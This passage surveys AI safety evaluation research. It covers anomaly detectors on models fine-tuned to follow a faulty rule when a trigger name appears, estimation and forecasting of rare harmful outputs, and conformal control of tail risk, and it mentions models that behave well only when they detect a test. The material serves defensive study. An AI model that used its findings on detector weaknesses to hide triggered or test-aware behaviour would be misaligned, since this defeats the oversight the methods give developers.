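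*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested such measures on models with a known change in behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out prompts with names from Bob's group among harder questions with new names.

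| Average AUROC over detectors | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection ranged from nearly perfect on arithmetic to chance on some other tasks. Llama never learned the faulty rule on three of the datasets, which explains some of its other low scores. But the detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the rule. Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks (correlation 0.97), so combining them would probably add little.

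The detectors had partly relied on names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with 16 of each kind, detection became harder on most datasets. Anyone using activation distance should therefore check that it doesn't just reflect an unfamiliar word or format.

These detectors detect unusual processing, which is not the same as error. On some questions the faulty rule gives the right answer, and Mahalanobis distance picked out Bob-like prompts at least as well on those questions as on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer. The AUROC was 0.750 with right answers and 0.712 with wrong ones for Llama, and 0.828 and 0.790 for Mistral. The distance was evidence of which rule the model was following, but not of whether the answer was right.

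The difference matters even when unusual inputs cause more errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions are unusual and the model gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. Flagging every unusual question then catches 15 errors and raises 35 false alarms. It misses the 95 errors on familiar questions, including any misconceptions the model has learned from frequent repetition.

A question's distance from a probe's training data may be more useful for deciding when to trust the probe. Yax and colleagues found that trained scores tended to track accuracy less closely on more distant questions. A large distance would then be a reason to ignore the probe's score and check the answer another way, even though the answer may be right.

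## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Some failures are so harmful that even one matters. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore needs to know how likely such failures are across all the queries the model will receive. If each of a million independent queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

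Ordinary tests are far too small to reveal such a risk.

Researchers estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's output probabilities or from the distribution of its hidden states. Internal uncertainty signals are computed from the same quantities but assess one answer at a time. They may not flag a rare failure, because a model that gives a harmful output on only one prompt in a billion may do so with full confidence.

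### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem formally. Given a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a yes-or-no property $C$ of outputs, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl[C(M(x)) = 1\bigr]$$

when random sampling would almost never find a case. Simply counting failures can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the count is zero either way.

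Wu and Hilton experimented on small transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. The models always chose the most likely next token, and the rare event was a model choosing one particular token. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model, then selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

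**Importance sampling** draws inputs from another distribution, $r$, under which the event is more common, and corrects for this with weights:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the input under $D$. Suppose the event occurs exactly when a prompt contains a trigger word, whose probability is one in a million under $D$ and one half under $r$. About 500 of 1,000 samples from $r$ then produce the event, each with a weight of 0.000002, and the average over all 1,000 is one in a million. Wu and Hilton tested two ways of finding a good $r$. One uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

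**Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to hidden states or logits from ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the event would occur, so it doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each final hidden state into its component along a chosen direction, $a$, and the remainder, $b$, so that the two are uncorrelated. It then pairs every $a$ with every $b$. With 65,536 real states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

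Both forms of importance sampling did better than QLD, and QLD did better than a simple Gaussian fit, which barely beat the best constant guess. The gradient method was stronger on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. To score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

Wu and Hilton's loss function gives a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no triggering input. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown risk couldn't do this because they wouldn't have the true probabilities.

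They remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for inputs that trigger a rare output can be hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Distribution shift is one of Wu and Hilton's main reasons for studying such small probabilities. An input that almost never occurs in training may become common in deployment, especially if an attacker chooses it. Each estimate holds only for the input distribution $D$ used to compute it. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment as under $D$, the failure probability can rise by a factor of at most 1,000, so $10^{-9}$ would become at most $10^{-6}$. But an attacker who knows a prompt that triggers the failure can send it every time,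 so this limit no longer applies. Wu and Hilton suggest making $D$ wide enough to include any input that deployment might bring. This would also cover a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, but it would spread the probability over so many inputs that the chance of failure would be much harder to estimate.

### Why uncorrelated parts can mislead

QLD is unbiased if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies this dependence as a source of bias.

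Suppose the two parts of a hidden state, $(a, b)$, take the values $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ equally often. Then $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated. If the model outputs the target token only when $a + b$ is at least 2, no real hidden state produces it. But $a$ and $b$ are each 1 in a quarter of the states, so pairing their values independently gives the event a probability of 1/16.

The estimate can also be too low. Suppose both parts are usually 0, but in the same 1% of states each is independently 10 or −10 with equal probability, so they are still uncorrelated. Both equal 10 in 0.25% of real states but in only 0.0025% of the artificial ones, so an event that requires this would look 100 times rarer than it is.

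Neither problem would arise if hidden states followed a joint Gaussian distribution, because uncorrelated parts would then be independent. But real hidden states have heavy tails, and a few dimensions have far larger values than the rest. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD mostly overestimated probabilities, and the bias was strongest for the rarest tokens.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu replace the pairing with multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let $s$ be a score that measures closeness to the event, with thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_K$, the last of which marks the event itself. Then

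$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

In their setting, $s$ is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins once $s$ passes 0. With 1,000 hidden states and a pass rate of one in ten, the procedure is:

1. Score all the states and set the threshold at the level that the top 100 reach.
2. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the top 100.
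3. Move the states around at random, rejecting any move that takes one below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches 0.

If this takes six levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Each factor comes from about 100 successes, whereas 6,000 ordinary samples would have less than a 1% chance of containing the rare failure even once.

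Moving hidden states requires a description of which states are likely, so Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution to states from real inputs. In their full method, GA-AMLS, each move combines a random step with a push towards more likely states. Ideal splitting gives an unbiased estimate for the distribution it samples from, which here is the fitted one. The fit treats the rescaled dimensions as independent, so GA-AMLS keeps the independence assumption but makes it explicit and replaceable. Some of the extreme states it finds may also not correspond to any possible text.

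If deployment inputs differ from those sampled, the developer has to collect new hidden states and refit the distribution. Even then, a rare kind of input missing from the new sample would not affect the fitted tail.

Splitting can also work without access to hidden states. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to prompts generated from the token vectors of a separate model. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long responses and how often ten of those models produce extremely repetitive ones. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models on the same prompts and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

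### The cost of underestimating a risk

To compare methods that sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu propose the shifted-power Bregman loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of guessing too low. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, and after rescaling so that the rarity of the event doesn't matter, the costs are:

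| | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The second row is the Itakura–Saito loss again. For any $\alpha$, an honest estimate minimises the expected loss, so the asymmetry doesn't reward deliberate exaggeration.

Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's models and inputs but left out the fitted curve. With $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens and no longer came first. With $\alpha = 2$, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate.

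The best estimator therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. QLD might suit an audit for catastrophic failures, while GA-AMLS might suit a team with limited time to investigate alarms. But QLD's bias is a crude safety margin because its size varies with the rarity of the event. A cautious user could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a chosen factor. GA-AMLS isn't ideal for this either, because its errors varied more from token to token than QLD's.

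The true values are also uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. A more important limitation is that all this evidence comes from tiny models, random tokens and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate.

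### Rare responses to a single query

In those experiments, the input was random and the output was fixed. A deployed model usually draws its tokens at random, so even a single query can have a small probability of a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

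A second model judged which responses were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of perfectly safe queries. No sampling method can reliably measure a risk well below the judge's false-alarm rate.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer the hidden states towards harmful responses, sample from this altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Mixing in some of the original model's probabilities, or switching back to it after the first few tokens, keeps the two models close so that the weights don't become extreme. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500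 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$.

An estimate of how likely one wording of a request is to produce a harmful response is a poor guide to what happens when users ask the same thing differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of harm was 0.00000014 for the original wording and 0.0014 for the riskiest paraphrase, 10,000 times higher. Direct sampling could not confirm the first figure, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high. But harmful responses did appear sooner when the researchers directly sampled responses to the paraphrases they had rated riskiest.

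*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a splitting method that samples only from the original model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups the unfinished responses by their hidden states or another indicator of how they are likely to end, then gives each group about the same number of continuations. For example, if one of two groups contains 10 of 1,000 equally weighted responses, it carries 1% of the total probability. The method expands those 10 responses to 500 copies with a weight of 0.00002 each, so the group still carries 1%. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in the rare event.

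Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the system forms the groups. A poor internal signal makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average, whereas a poor fit in GA-AMLS biases the result. The method is therefore a good way to use an internal signal whose calibration is unknown. An unbiased method can still be unreliable, though, if it returns zero in most runs and a large number in a few. In tests on safety-related tasks, Liu and colleagues' method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. Its estimates apply to one fixed prompt, so like those of Angell and colleagues, they don't carry over to different prompts.

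Methods that produce many examples of a failure help researchers explore what it looks like as well as estimate how probable it is. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two tasks. But as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. Forecasting avoids this by extrapolating from milder cases.

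### Forecasting from extremes

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, score each test query by its elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even when no sampled response fails, since a probability of 0.001 is closer to trouble than one of 0.000001. They transform each probability $p$ into

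$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that under certain conditions the upper tail follows

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They forecast the worst of $n$ queries by finding the score at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$.

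Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is one in a million, which gives a score of −2.63, and the fitted line rises by 0.46 for every tenfold increase in queries. The highest probability is then forecast to be about 0.00016 among 10,000 queries and about 0.004 among 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in queries raises it about 4,000-fold.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries, the share of queries above a chosen probability, and the chance that at least one response fails. Their main tests used requests for dangerous information and extrapolated from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments of up to 500,000. Their method fits a line to the highest scores, while the baseline fits a bell curve to all of them. An error of 1 in the table means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

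| Average error in powers of ten | Line through the top scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting only the top scores helps, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

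Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of conveying the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In that experiment, the average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of forecasts were right about whether that probability would exceed 0.5. However, the probabilities were larger here, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

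Angell and colleagues' importance sampling can estimate elicitation probabilities for harmful responses in general. Their estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. This was an easy test of generalisation because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first with different wording.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they study only changes in the number of queries. If deployment brings a new kind of query, the line describes the tail of the wrong distribution. They suggest building the test set from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment, but attackers may adapt to the model in the meantime.

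### Making tail risk easier to forecast

A forecast can fail badly even without a distribution shift. Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. The first is chance variation in the top scores, which no training can remove, although its size depends on how spread out the scores are. The second is that the true tail may curve away from the line. The third is a rare kind of query missing from the test set but present in deployment, which makes the forecast too low.

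They illustrate the missing kind of prompt with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 random prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The problem also appeared with real prompts. On user messages marked as toxic, the forecast probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

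To improve forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and use the squared forecast error as the loss. A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without protection against this, the highest probability of leaking the password on held-out prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would directly raise a risk score. Another version is designed to change the model as little as possible.

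| Setting | Version | Squared forecast error divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Password game | Main | About 60 |
| Grid navigation with traps | Main | 14 |
| Password game | Gentle | 4.4 |
| Toxic user messages | Gentle | 3.2 |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction means the typical error shrank nearly eightfold, and a 3.2-fold reduction means it almost halved. In the password game, training directly against leaks made the model about as safe as training for predictability did, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the navigation task, where a small network steered an agent around a grid, ordinary training for better performance reduced the squared error by a factor of 15, slightly more than training for predictability did. The advantage of training for predictability is therefore clear in only one of the two main settings. The evidence from natural prompts is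 also more modest, with better forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score measured only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum examined 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter version of the model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

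They also tested a distribution shift. When the test set contained only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment set contained the other types, the original model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by about as much as training without it, but this required examples from the deployment distribution. Nothing comparable protects against an unanticipated shift. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be extremely close by standard overall measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

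### Controlling the average of the worst losses

Another approach limits the severity of bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss among the worst cases. At level $\beta = 0.9$, it is the average over the worst 10%. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, give the general formula, which also handles ties:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(L) = \min_{c}\left\{c + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L-c,\,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

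Suppose that of 100 responses, 90 have a toxicity score of 0.05, five have 0.3 and five have 0.9. The mean is 0.105 and the 90th percentile is 0.05, so neither looks alarming. The CVaR at level 0.9, which is the mean of the worst 10% of scores, is 0.6.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, adapt conformal methods to keep CVaR below a chosen limit. They start with a set of prompts, several responses to each, and human toxicity ratings of the responses. An automatic scorer also rates every response, and the system may use only those whose scores pass a threshold. For each possible threshold, the researchers take the worst human rating among the allowed responses to each prompt, then compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these ratings. They choose the most permissive threshold such that the bound is below the limit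 at that threshold and at every stricter one. In deployment, the system generates responses until one passes.

With enough calibration prompts, the CVaR stays within the limit at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, even if the automatic scorer is poor. A poor scorer only makes the system reject more responses before it finds an acceptable one. In tests on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, the method kept the average CVaR within the target. The "human" ratings in these tests came from a standard toxicity classifier, and the automatic scorer was a copy retrained on biased data, so the experiment tests the statistics more than agreement with people.

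CVaR at this level is not very useful for one-in-a-million failures. If the loss is 1 in such a failure and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.00001. Setting $\beta$ close enough to 1 to isolate these failures would require millions of rated prompts. The method is better suited to losses that are uncommon but still appear in the calibration data.

The guarantee also applies only if deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting as a remedy but don't test it. Yeh and colleagues likewise assume exchangeable data. Their method controls CVaR on average over calibration sets and can train the model together with the threshold. They tested it on tumour images and battery storage, not on language models.

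A later method avoids the assumption by adjusting the threshold during deployment. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) update the threshold $\lambda$ after each observed loss $L_t$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \gamma(\ell_t - \alpha), \qquad \ell_t = c_t + \frac{\max(L_t - c_t,\,0)}{1-\beta}$$

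Here $\alpha$ is the limit on CVaR, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $c_t$ is a running estimate of the loss at which the worst cases begin. Earlier online methods control a simple average of losses. CVaR is not a simple average, so the formula for $\ell_t$ converts it into a quantity the system can average. With $\beta = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $c_t = 0.2$, a loss of 0.1 loosens the threshold by $0.1\gamma$, while a loss of 0.7 tightens it by $4.9\gamma$.

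After $T$ responses, the CVaR of the losses that occurred exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. This holds for any sequence of prompts, including one chosen by an attacker. But the constant can be large. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.9$, the proof allows an excess of about 0.3 after 10,000 responses and 0.03 after a million. For the worst 1% of losses, the bound is still uninformative after a million responses, although actual performance may be much better. The system also has to learn the loss of each response soon after giving it. And because the guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, it doesn't rule out a single catastrophic response.
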